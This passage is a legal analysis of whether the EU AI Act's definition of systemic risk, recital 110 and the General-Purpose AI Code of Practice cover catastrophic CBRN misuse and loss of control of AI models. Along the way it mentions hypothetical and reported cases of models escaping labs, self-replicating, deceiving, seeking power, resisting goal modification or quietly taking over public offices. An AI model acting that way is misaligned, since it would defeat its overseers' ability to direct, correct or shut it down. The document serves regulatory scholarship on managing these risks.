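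The Act's exclusions for research leave more room for argument. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Whether an "internal-only research model" qualifies depends on the kind of research, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, to draw the line. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas improving a production process counts as product research. By this analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but an agent that helps build next year's commercial model would not. The analogy is helpful but not binding, and REACH's tonnage limit has no equivalent for AI research.

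The separate exclusion for work before release, in Article 2(8), does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system "for its intended purpose" to collect reliable data. An accidental escape is not a test of that kind, so it is hard to argue that agents that break out onto the internet during a laboratory test have turned it into a real-world one.

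### What "development" adds

Since Article 55(1)(b) lists development separately from release and use, the legislators must have expected some risks to arise before release. A duty that began only at release would come too late to address them. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and a model capable of escaping during development could have done so in the first week of such a period.

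But the word "development" gives less support for covering a model that its developer never releases. Article 55 binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and Article 3(3) defines a provider of a model as someone who develops it and places it on the market. "Development" describes where a risk may come from and doesn't determine whose models the Act covers. Pistillo likewise separates the scope of the Act from the duties that apply before release to models within it.

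The best reading is that "development" extends the duty to the period before marketing, for a model that the developer markets or is treated as marketing under recital 97. Article 52 supports this reading, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise months before there is a product. If a model stays in-house permanently, the developer's duty still depends on recital 97.

This dispute has already reached the regulator. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that incidents inside AI laboratories were the first test of enforcement. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the July break-in. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. A small part of the July activity came from a model that OpenAI sells, so an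 escape involving only unreleased models would be a harder case for the AI Office.

The table below assumes that the developer in the loss-of-control case also sells its model in the EU. If it doesn't, the outcome in every row depends first on how the dispute over scope is resolved, and then on whether the agent's work or its escape can spread the risk to others. "Value chain" here means the AI value chain.

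| Is a market impact necessary? | What must spread? | Misuse case | Control case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, an economic one | The risk | Passes: an epidemic stops trade and travel, and products built on the model offer the same help | Passes if the model could seriously disrupt services or trade; fails if it would only occupy servers |
| Yes, an economic one | The effects | Fails: the disease spreads between people, not through AI products | Usually fails: passes only if the damage travels through companies in the AI value chain |
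| Yes, but harm to rights and institutions counts | The risk | Passes, as above | Passes even for a quiet takeover of public offices |
| Yes, but harm to rights and institutions counts | The effects | Fails, as above | Usually fails, as above |
| No, harm to a protected interest is enough | The risk | Passes: harm to public health is enough | Passes if harm to a protected interest is foreseeable |
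| No, harm to a protected interest is enough | The effects | Fails, as above | Usually fails, as above |

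## What do recital 110 and the drafting history show about the legislators' intent?

Both test cases depend partly on questions that the articles leave open, such as what has to spread along the value chain. Recital 110 is the natural place to look for answers because it is the only passage in the Act that mentions both CBRN risks and problems of controlling a model.

### What the recital covers

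Recital 110, as it appears on the European Commission's page, opens with harms that systemic risks "include, but are not limited to": major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious harm to public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. These are outcomes, whatever their cause. An epidemic seriously harms public health, and an escaped model that shuts down hospitals disrupts a critical sector. The recital therefore supports including both test cases even before it mentions weapons or control.

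The recital then lists factors that raise or lower systemic risks, including misuse, autonomy, access to tools and whether a model's guardrails can be removed. It also describes these risks as arising "along the entire lifecycle of the model", which is consistent with including a model's escape during development.

Only after that does it report that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention to" a list of risks:

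- intentional misuse, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent"
- CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons
- the ability to help with cyberattacks
- the effects of tool use, such as a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy
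- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community.

The control clause is narrower than loss of control in general, because it refers to issues "relating to alignment". A model that escapes by following careless instructions isn't misaligned, so the clause may not cover it. But the clause on models that copy themselves has no such limit, so it covers a model that escapes by copying itself, whatever its goals were.

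### Did the legislators adopt these risks or only report them?

A provider could point to the change of verb in recital 110. The legislators wrote that systemic risks "include" major accidents, but about loss of control they wrote only that international approaches had "so far" identified a need to pay attention to it, which sounds provisional.

The likely origins of the wording weaken this argument. The opening list resembles Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess the spread of illegal content and "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on matters such as elections and public security. The later list follows the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 countries published on 30 October 2023, and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in England on 1 November.

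The clause on misuse and control repeats the Bletchley Declaration word for word, from "potential intentional misuse" to "alignment with human intent". This match almost proves a link, although the Act never names the Declaration. Most of the recital's other items come from the G7 code, including CBRN weapons, self-replication and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The G7 had adapted several of them from promises that American AI companies made to the White House in July 2023.

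The legislators copied the G7 code carelessly. The code refers to lower barriers to weapons "including for non-state actors", the group that the misuse case is about. The recital omits "non-state actors" but keeps "including for", so it now reads "including for weapons development". The clause on cyberattacks also lost a few words and is no longer grammatical. It is therefore hard to believe that the legislators chose "include" and "identified" to give the two lists different legal effects. More probably, each list kept the wording of its source.

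The EU and six of its member states signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the EU takes part in the G7. The provider is therefore also wrong to treat the international approaches as other people's concerns. Both of the recital's lists mention discrimination and false information, so the international list can't be a collection of risks that the legislators declined to adopt.

Still, "pay attention to" does not mean "include". The best reading is that the legislators endorsed the international lists as places to look for systemic risks, without deciding that every item on them always is one. In practice, this gives the Commission most of what it needs to expect providers to examine these risks, because Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks and a provider would struggle to explain why it never examined a danger that recital 110 singles out.

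### What a recital can do in EU law

The leading case on recitals is the European Court of Justice's *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), case C-162/97. Sweden had prosecuted three people over semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed whose calves often need a Caesarean delivery. An EU directive barred member states from refusing semen from bulls that had passed the required tests in another member state. Its recitals added that breeding must avoid "any impairment of the pedigree" and that bulls must be free of hereditary defects. The Swedish court asked whether the recitals allowed a national ban.

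The Court answered that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from an act's provisions. It also found that the recital did not contradict the directive, because the legislators had set up the system of tests to keep defective bulls out.

In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), case C-136/04, the European Court of Justice extended the rule from exceptions to interpretation. A German company had received an EU refund for exporting cheese. The customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was meant for processing and, according to a recital, the refunds were calculated for cheese "intended for direct consumption". The Court held that nobody can rely on a preamble to interpret provisions "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". Cheese for processing could qualify if its type and composition matched one of the listed product codes.

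In both cases, the recital would have taken away something that the articles granted. The Commission would instead use recital 110 to clarify open-ended words in a definition, which the case law allows. In Casa Fleischhandel (215/88, 1989), the Court held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In Puppinck (C-418/18 P, 2019), it called recitals important for interpretation because they may clarify what the legislators intended. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), an article on the legal responsibility of AI developers, describes the Act's recitals as "nonbinding but clarifying".

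### Does recital 110 clarify the definition or add to it?

Recital 110 clarifies which interests the Act protects. Article 3(65) refers to "public security" without explaining it, and the recital shows that the legislators were thinking of critical sectors and infrastructure as well as violence. The recital's reference to democratic processes also gives some support for treating the quiet takeover of tax and benefit offices as a systemic risk, although the recital doesn't mention public administration.

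Recital 110 is weaker evidence that loss of control is reasonably foreseeable. Legislators can't make an event foreseeable by mentioning it, and they can see a "need to pay attention" to it without believing it is plausible. But the recital makes it harder to dismiss the danger as one that only a few researchers took seriously. A court would still want the technical evidence, most of which dates from after the Act.

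Recital 110 helps the Commission answer the objection that misalignment fails the specificity requirement because it is a tendency and not a capability. The legislators expressly connected control with alignment and still discussed it under systemic risks, so they evidently did not think that alignment problems fell outside the category.

However, being on the list doesn't make a risk specific to the most advanced models, since bias and disinformation are on it too. Each risk still has to meet that requirement on its own facts.

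The recital does not clarify the market and propagation requirements, because it mentions neither the Union market nor the value chain. Its opening list is also broader than the definition in Article 3(65). The list treats "any" foreseeable negative effect on public security as a systemic risk, whereas the definition requires a significant impact and a risk that can spread at scale. Under Milch-Kontor, the article prevails over the recital, so the Commission could not fine a provider for ignoring a harm that appears in recital 110 but does not meet the definition.

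Recital 110 clarifies Article 3(65) as long as the Commission uses it to interpret the definition of systemic risk, but it would add to the article if the Commission treated a listed risk as systemic without requiring it to meet the definition.

### How the definition took shape

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no special rules for general-purpose models. On 14 June 2023, the full Parliament adopted a position based on a committee report led by Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache and published on 22 May (European Parliament, 2023). The position added Article 28b on "foundation models", a common name for large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The article would have required providers of these models to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

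These duties applied to every foundation model, with no separate class for systemic risk. Parliament's position included human control, but as a general principle for all AI. In the final Act, that principle appears only in recital 27.

In a September 2023 note, the Council of the EU still listed foundation models among the unresolved political issues. Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach that autumn, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The compromise applied the heavier duties only to the most capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the deal, describes this in its subtitle as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

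By 28 November, a definition of systemic risk had appeared in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Council's presidency sent to the member states' ambassadors before the last round of talks. When those talks opened eight days later, the negotiators had a much-changed draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). It already contains the sentence on international approaches, with the control clause in its final form.

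It is not certain who proposed either. The presidency presented its text as a merger of the Council's and Parliament's positions. The December draft marks its changes against a "Commission compromise proposal", so the Commission probably wrote at least some of the earlier wording. Neither document identifies the author of the sentence on control. That sentence may be slightly older than the December draft, since the November package left many recitals for later.

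The definition went through three main versions.

| Date of text | Market condition | Link to the harms | Harms named | Spread along the value chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | None in the definition | None | Serious negative impact on products, capital, services and society as a whole, including risks to national security, public policy and public health | Not mentioned |
| 6 December 2023 and 26 January 2024 | Impact on the "internal market due to its reach" | "and with" | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Required |
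| 13 March 2024 and final text | Impact on the "Union market due to their reach" | "or due to" | As in December | Required |

In the November draft, the market condition was one of the ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. To meet it, a model needed "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", which the draft presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access. By 6 December the negotiators had removed that route and put nearly the same words into the definition of systemic risk, which explains why the phrase fits so badly there. This history also supports the reading that the models, not each separate risk, must have the market impact, especially since "its reach" later became "their reach". But the German version supports the opposite reading, and a court cannot ignore it because of a discarded draft.

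The change from "internal market" to "Union market" came later, between January and March 2024. An epidemic that closes borders damages the internal market, because that market is the EU's area of free movement. Nothing suggests that the legislators meant the new term to exclude such damage, so the older wording helps rebut a provider's claim that "Union market" refers only to sales of AI products.

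The negotiators replaced "national security" with "public security" in the list of harms, which fits the treaty rule that national security is the member states' responsibility. This kept security as a protected interest but avoided a term that would have invited a dispute over the EU's powers. They also dropped "public policy", so its absence from Article 3(65) looks deliberate, which strengthens the argument that the definition doesn't cover ordinary crime.

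The propagation requirement entered the text in the same eight days. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, a summary of the political deal, refers to powerful models "that may pose systemic risks along the value chain". In that description, the risk spreads, as in the French and Spanish versions, rather than the harmful effects, as in the German one. This is only a summary, but it helps the Commission in both test cases.

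Another change matters for loss of control. The November draft required providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from placing a model on the market, putting it into service or using it, and the December draft added "development" to that list. The December draft also dropped a sentence that had excluded research and development before release from the definition of a general-purpose model, but a similar exclusion was back by January. The negotiators evidently wanted providers to consider dangers that arise before release without regulating every laboratory experiment, but they never drew a clear line between the two.

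### When "and" became "or"

Until early 2024, the definition of systemic risk required both a significant impact on the internal market due to reach *and* negative effects on a protected interest. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a presidency note of 26 January that sets out the agreed text, still used this wording. In the version that Parliament adopted on 13 March, which the Council reproduced, the impact may be due to reach *or* negative effects. The Council's final text for signature keeps "or".

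The change makes the definition easier to meet. Suppose a developer sells a model for advanced biology to only 20 laboratories, and someone at one of them could use it to start an epidemic. Under the January text, the developer could argue that a model with 20 customers has too little reach to affect the market, however many people might die. Under the final text, the epidemic's effect on the market is enough. The change matters even more for loss of control, because a model that runs mainly inside its developer's systems has very little reach.

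A provider might object that nobody agreed to the new wording politically. It presumably came from the lawyer linguists, who check that an EU law is legally sound and consistent in every language but are not supposed to change its substance. The January text was "subject to revision by the lawyer linguists", though no published explanation confirms that this revision produced the new wording.

The objection should fail, because the legislators enacted the revised text. Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 21 May 2024. An earlier compromise cannot legally override the text that both institutions adopted. The French, German and Spanish versions also treat reach and negative effects as alternative causes of the market impact.

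But the drafting history counts against an even broader reading, under which harm to a protected interest is enough without any market impact. Every published draft since 6 December had required market impact, and this reading implies that a language check made it optional. The revisers more likely kept the requirement and allowed the impact to have either of two causes.

The EU can also correct wording errors in a law. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2025) restored a missing "not" in the German definition of a biometric categorisation system, whose omission had turned an exception into a requirement. Its Spanish, German and French corrections do not change Article 3(65) or recital 110, and neither do the Spanish and Dutch corrections in the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum/Rectificatif* (2026). This is slight evidence that nobody in charge considers "or" a mistake. It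 also leaves the German and Spanish versions with different wording on what must spread.

### Autonomy, tools and "international approaches"

Two binding provisions support the recital's emphasis on control. The first, Annex XIII, lists the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk. The draft of 28 November listed only the model's size or training data, the cost of training and performance benchmarks. The final annex is longer. As quoted by Kierans and colleagues, it states that evaluations of a model's capabilities should consider "its level of autonomy and scalability", and it also mentions the tools the model can use.

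A model needs autonomy and tools to escape, so their addition fits a concern with control. But they also make an agent commercially useful. A model that can book travel and write software on its own has more influence on the economy than one that only answers questions, and the legislators may have had that influence in mind. Under Annex XIII, the Commission considers autonomy when it decides which models to regulate, but this doesn't establish that the providers of those models must assess loss of control as a risk.

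The other provision is Article 56(1), under which the AI Office must encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The phrase is older than the list in recital 110. In the November draft, it was part of a requirement that providers of models with systemic risk help the Commission with such codes. By 6 December, the negotiators had moved it to the article on codes of practice, and the recital now described what those approaches had identified.

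The phrase "international approaches" in Article 56(1) would be very vague on its own, so it is natural to read it together with recital 110. Cole (2024), in *AI Regulation and Governance*, found that standards and codes of conduct were emerging around the world while binding laws remained rare. The phrase therefore almost certainly covers non-binding texts such as the G7 code and the Bletchley Declaration.

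This gives the recital's list limited support in a binding article. The AI Office must take international approaches into account, but it doesn't have to follow them. The instruction also covers codes on ordinary documentation and copyright, so it isn't specific to systemic risk. And it concerns how codes are drawn up. If a future summit declared a new AI risk, the AI Office might have to consider it, but the definition in Article 3(65) would stay the same.

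### What negotiators have said, and why it counts for little

Gstrein and colleagues report that during the negotiations, Kai Zenner, digital policy adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said Parliament wanted a "holistic value chain" approach, with testing and risk assessment early in a model's development, whatever its final application. This supports the view that the value chain runs from the developer to the products built on its model, and that a provider's duties begin before release. However, Zenner was describing Parliament's goals, and the Council had its own.

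In March 2025, a group of MEPs who had worked on the Act objected that a draft of the Code of Practice made the assessment of some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. They insisted that the legislators had meant providers to assess these risks. They did not ask the drafters to remove CBRN risks or loss of control, which the draft kept mandatory. This mildly helps the Commission's case, but the MEPs' objection to one omission doesn't necessarily mean they endorsed the rest of the draft.

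EU courts would give such later statements by negotiators very little weight. In Antonissen (C-292/89, 1991), the Court of Justice held that a declaration recorded in the Council's minutes when it adopted a law on free movement had no legal significance, because the wording of the law did not refer to it. One negotiator's later memory is an even weaker basis for interpretation, since it is neither official nor recorded at the time of adoption. Hundreds of people help write a law of this kind, and those who give interviews afterwards may not be typical.

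Official drafts can carry more weight. In Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami (C-583/11 P, 2013), the Court used the drafting history of a treaty article to help decide what "regulatory act" meant. But even official summaries can mislead. In a note of January 2024, the presidency told ambassadors that, after Article 1, the text referred only to risks to "health, safety and fundamental rights". But the definition of systemic risk in the note's annex also covers public security and society as a whole.

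## Did the Code of Practice and the Commission's guidance go beyond the Act?

Recital 110 presents CBRN risks and problems of control as dangers that deserve attention, but does not settle whether they are always systemic risks. Companies that sign the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter must treat both as systemic risks, whether or not they believe that these risks meet the definition in Article 3(65). The Code goes further than the Act here, but the practical difference is modest, because Article 55 already requires providers to assess "possible" systemic risks.

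### How six risks became four

The independent experts who chaired the drafting published three drafts before the final text of 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in November, would have had signatories treat six risks as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN risks, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The chairs had no settled test for choosing these risks, and in the same part of the draft they asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

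The chairs published their criteria a month later. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reduced the list to five by moving automated AI research into a broader risk called "loss of human oversight". Some of the criteria, including the specificity requirement, came from Article 3(65). But the chairs shortened "a significant impact on the Union market" to "significant impact" and left out the propagation requirement. Those two conditions give a provider its best arguments against including catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

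Other criteria in the December draft had no source in the definition. The chairs considered whether a harm would be fast, irreversible or likely to set off other harms, and whether a few people could cause it. They also considered whether major international documents recognised the risk, whether a provider could assess it, and whether companies or scientists had already shown that assessing it was possible. These are sensible ways to decide which risks a code should deal with first, but a company's ability to test for a risk doesn't make that risk systemic in law.

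In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks. Carey notes that it moved risks to fundamental rights into a category for "potential consideration". The draft committed signatories to "selecting and further characterising" the risks significant enough to need more work, and left the details to a separate document. A model safety policy that METR based mainly on this draft covers the same four risks as the final Code.

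| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Manipulation | Listed, together with disinformation | Listed if large-scale and harmful | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of "loss of human oversight" | No separate entry | A possible cause of loss of control |
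| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Listed if illegal | Optional | Not listed, but providers must consider non-discrimination when they look for other risks |

Discrimination was most likely dropped because the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and much weaker models also discriminate. CBRN risks and loss of control stayed on the list throughout.

The definition of loss of control changed more than its place on the list did. In December 2024, the definition covered the inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI that "may as a result pose threats to public safety" or lead to other systemic risks. The final definition no longer mentions any resulting harm.

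### Where the final definitions come from

The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, briefly defines each of the four "specified systemic risks". The table traces the main words in two of those definitions to the Act.

| Words in the Code | Source in the Act |
|---|---|
| **CBRN** | |
| "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear" | Recital 110 |
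| "lowering the barriers to entry" | Recital 110, in nearly the same words |
| "design, development, acquisition" and "use" of weapons | Recital 110 |
| "attacks or accidents" | Partly recital 110, which mentions intentional misuse and major accidents, but not CBRN accidents |
| "increasing the potential impact achieved" | Neither Article 3(65) nor recital 110, though it matches "severity" in Article 3(2) |
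| "release, distribution" and "materials" | Neither |
| **Loss of control** | |
| "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Neither; recital 110 mentions only "issues of control" |
| "misalignment with human intent" | Recital 110 |
| misalignment with human "values" | Neither |
| "self-replication" | Recital 110 |
| "autonomously creating or improving AI models" | Partly recital 110, which mentions models training other models |
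| "deception", "resistance to goal modification", "power-seeking behaviour" | Neither |

None of these words comes from Article 3(65). This is only weak evidence that the Code went beyond the Act, because the article sets a test and the Code gives examples, which wouldn't be expected to repeat the test's wording.

The additions to the CBRN definition are minor. Someone who wants to start an epidemic has to release the pathogen, so adding "release" to the recital's list of activities only fills in a missing step. The additions to loss of control matter more. Recital 110 links control to alignment, whereas the Code covers any loss of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, with misalignment as only one possible cause. The Code therefore covers a model that escapes by following careless instructions, which the recital's clause on control may not.

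Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control also includes some harmless events. For example, a research team might lose the password to a rented server and be unable to shut down an old model for a week, during which the model answers a few test questions and puts nobody in danger. But the definition begins with "Risks from", and the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a sensible reader would exclude this case. The December 2024 wording excluded it more clearly.

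### How the Code restates the Act's test

The Code keeps the legal test in a separate appendix on the "essential characteristics" of systemic risks. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and it must have a significant impact on the Union market. The Code adds that "said impact" can spread at scale across the value chain.

The English text of Article 3(65) is ambiguous on two points, and this paraphrase resolves both in ways that make it harder for the risks on the Code's own list to qualify. It attributes the market impact to each risk rather than to the model. It also requires the *impact* to spread along the value chain, as the German version of the Act does, and a deliberately started epidemic does not meet that requirement. Read literally, the Code lists CBRN attacks as a systemic risk but also sets a condition that many of them cannot meet.

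A provider would gain little by quoting this against the Commission, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation of the same terms. A loose paraphrase in an appendix therefore cannot narrow Article 3(65). The drafters probably didn't notice the difference. They based the list on the types, nature and sources of risk and on international approaches, and a signatory doesn't have to test the four listed risks against the essential characteristics again.

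The Code treats those four risks as systemic automatically, without applying the Act's legal test. If a signatory's new model gives almost no help to someone making a pathogen, the company could argue under the Act alone that the model presents no systemic risk of that kind. Under the Code, it must still describe how an attack might happen, test the model and estimate the risk. It may then conclude that the risk is acceptable, using criteria it set for itself in advance.

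The more obvious additions to the Act are in a different part of the Code, which gives examples for providers to consider when they look for further systemic risks. The examples include "non-human welfare" and risks from "concentration of power", neither of which appears in Article 3(65) or recital 110. A risk to farm animals could be systemic only if it also affected one of the protected interests, for instance through a disease that spreads to people. But a signatory can reject these examples after analysis.

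### The Guidelines and the questions and answers

In December 2024, the AI Office doubted that the list belonged in the Code. In an information box in the second draft, it called systemic risk "a fundamental notion within the AI Act" that must have the same meaning for all providers, including those that don't sign the Code. It concluded that the list might ultimately be "better placed" in its own guidelines.

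The Commission's Guidelines of July 2025 explain which models fall under the rules and how a provider can contest a classification. They loosely paraphrase the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) but don't list specific risks, so they can't have added catastrophic misuse or loss of control to the Act.

The Commission's published questions and answers include both loss of control and catastrophic misuse. They describe systemic risks as risks of "large-scale harm" from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Their examples are lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and "unintended issues of control" over autonomous models. The reference to the most advanced models comes from Article 3(64), and "large-scale" echoes "at scale" in Article 3(65). The examples come from recital 110, but the Commission dropped the words "relating to alignment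 with human intent" and added "autonomous", which the recital uses elsewhere.

This short explanation also leaves out the Union market and the value chain. That is forgivable in a summary for the public, but it would be too broad as a legal definition, because it would cover large-scale harm that never affected the Union market. The Commission doesn't present it as a definition. It has also described the purpose of these documents modestly, writing in its Digital Omnibus proposal that the Code and its guidelines "build clarity regarding the applicable rules".

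In practice, the Commission now uses the Code's list of systemic risks as its working list. Vanschoren's study of how to test for systemic risks, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, took its examples from the Code. This gives the list influence beyond the companies that signed the Code, but not legal force.

### The complaint that the Code goes too far

Meta made the best-known objection. On 18 July 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not identify those measures, so his statement is not evidence that Meta objected to the list of risks.

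CBRN was probably not the main problem, because Meta's own Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 already covered chemical and biological weapons, as well as cyberattacks. It did not cover loss of control, so the Code did go further than Meta's policy on that point.

Other companies mostly complained about other things. Google signed the whole Code but warned about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI called the copyright provisions an overreach and signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the list. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, called the burden on providers disproportionate. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had voiced support for the Code.

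The organisational commitments would be better evidence for Meta's point. Signatories promise to foster a healthy risk culture, which can include regularly informing staff about the company's whistleblower policy. Article 55 doesn't mention either. The chairs could reply that these measures help companies carry out a duty that is in the Act, since a company can hardly manage serious risks if its engineers are afraid to report them. That reply is reasonable, but it concerns how to manage risks and doesn't help determine which risks are systemic.

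### The complaint that the Code leaves out fundamental rights

Civil-society groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology Europe, and the MEPs who objected to the March 2025 draft, made the opposite complaint. They said the drafters concentrated on catastrophes and neglected harms that already occur.

Hacker and colleagues say the final Code has a "fundamental rights gap". They note that fundamental rights are among the five general types of risk, and that the Code's list of dangerous capabilities includes those that could seriously infringe such rights. But the four specified risks barely mention rights, except under harmful manipulation. Signatories can still identify discrimination and false information as risks through the structured process for finding additional ones. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers and the AI Office will take that process seriously when the Code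 focuses so clearly on the four specified risks.

Hacker and colleagues are probably right about the effect on companies' priorities. Their legal argument is weaker, because discrimination that is about equally bad in old and new models does not meet the specificity requirement as they read it. The gap therefore comes largely from the Act, which they also criticise and want legislators to amend.

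The Code's drafters used recital 110 selectively. The recital is the main source for the entries on CBRN and loss of control, but it also names harmful bias and discrimination. If being in the recital were enough, discrimination would belong on the list too. The specificity requirement is a good reason to treat discrimination differently, but the drafters didn't give that reason in the Code, so the choice looks more arbitrary than it needs to.

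Neither complaint shows that catastrophic risks fall outside Article 3(65). The MEPs and Hacker and colleagues want a longer list, and the drafts of November and December 2024 show that one list can include discrimination and both catastrophic risks. If a model's discrimination meets the definition, Article 55 requires the provider to deal with it even though the Code leaves it off the list, and even if the provider has fully followed the Code on the four listed risks.

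### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody has to sign it. The European Commission says the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the "small number of providers of the most advanced models". A company that rejects the Code's list of risks can follow its own method and defend it under the Act.

However, a company that refuses to sign the Code is still affected by it. In the Guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider could compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. CSET describes the Code as a useful signal of the rigour the Commission might expect from all providers. If Meta left loss of control out of its assessments, it would have to explain why, and the Code would be the obvious point of comparison. This would put pressure on Meta, but it could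 still argue that Article 3(65) doesn't cover the risk.

Signing the Code gives companies less legal protection than some commentators suggest. CSET and Hacker and colleagues both write that signatories benefit from a presumption of conformity, but under the Act that presumption comes from following official European standards. Zacherl (2025), a former vice-chair of the Code, reproduces its objectives in *Code of Practice*, and they state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signing is therefore not a complete defence, though the list is not a trap for companies that stay out.

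Another reply is that the Act takes precedence over the Code. Besides the rule in the glossary, the Code's ninth recital says that "in instances of doubt" signatories are to interpret the appendix containing the list in the light of the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk. The November 2024 draft already had a similar rule, so this was not a late concession.

This rule can narrow a listed risk that is too broad. It excludes the forgotten server example, which involves no serious harm to anyone. But it can't remove an entry such as loss of control, which the drafters clearly meant to include. The glossary's priority rule goes further. If the Court of Justice decided that loss of control cannot meet the definition in Article 3(65), a signatory could fairly argue that the entry, though still in the Code, no longer described a systemic risk.

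The best reply is Article 56(2), under which codes of practice should identify the kinds of systemic risk and their sources. Under Recital 116, which the AI Office quoted in the December draft, the Code should also help establish a "risk taxonomy", an organised list of kinds of risk. The legislators knew that their definition in Article 3(65) was abstract and expected someone to prepare examples, so a code that only repeated it would not have done what they asked.

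But permission to identify systemic risks doesn't let the Code's drafters change the Act's definition of the term. They could list CBRN risks and loss of control, and a court can still check whether both meet that definition.

### What the legislators may leave to others

Some scholars think the problem lies in the Act itself, because the legislators left too much of this work to companies, experts and the Commission. EU law limits what legislators can delegate.

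The oldest limit comes from Meroni v High Authority (9/56, 1958). In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal. It left much of the work to two bodies under Belgian private law, which calculated how much each steelmaker owed. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment, which the Court annulled. The judges held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion to make policy. They reasoned that delegating such discretion would pass responsibility to someone the treaty had not entrusted with it.

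The Court has since applied this *Meroni* doctrine less strictly. In United Kingdom v Parliament and Council (C-270/12, 2014), it let the EU's financial markets agency keep an emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall. The agency had some discretion, but the legislators had set detailed conditions for using the power.

Under a related rule, only the legislators can decide the essential elements of a law. Parliament v Council (C-355/10, 2012) concerned rules the Council had adopted for patrols at the EU's sea borders. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, detain the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. The Council had treated them as an addition to the existing border code. The Court annulled them because such powers require political choices and interfere seriously with people's rights. Parliament and the Council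 therefore had to decide on them together in a law.

That judgment also shows that a text can be binding even if it is labelled non-binding. The Council had described part of its rules as non-binding guidelines, but the Court looked at their effect and found that they were meant to be binding, because they had to form part of the plan for every patrol.

### Palumbo's argument

In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo (2026) argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act exceed these limits. His shorter account from 2025 explains that companies must decide what vague public values such as public security require, and may have to weigh them against people's rights. The Commission supervises those decisions and can influence them. Yet under the case law, he argues, the legislators themselves should settle controversial questions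 that require balancing conflicting interests. Palumbo concludes that systemic-risk management "risks infringing core principles" of EU law.

The history of the Code supports part of this argument. The December 2024 draft listed discrimination as a systemic risk, and the March 2025 draft made it optional. No scientific discovery in those three months explains the change. The chairs had to decide which harms deserved most attention, and people disagree about that for political as well as technical reasons.

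The *Meroni* argument mostly fails as an objection to the Code. The Belgian bodies calculated sums that steelmakers had to pay, whereas the chairs of the Code had no power over any company and their list is not binding in itself. Only the Commission can open proceedings against a provider, and it must do so under the Act. The EU courts, not the chairs, decide what Article 3(65) means.

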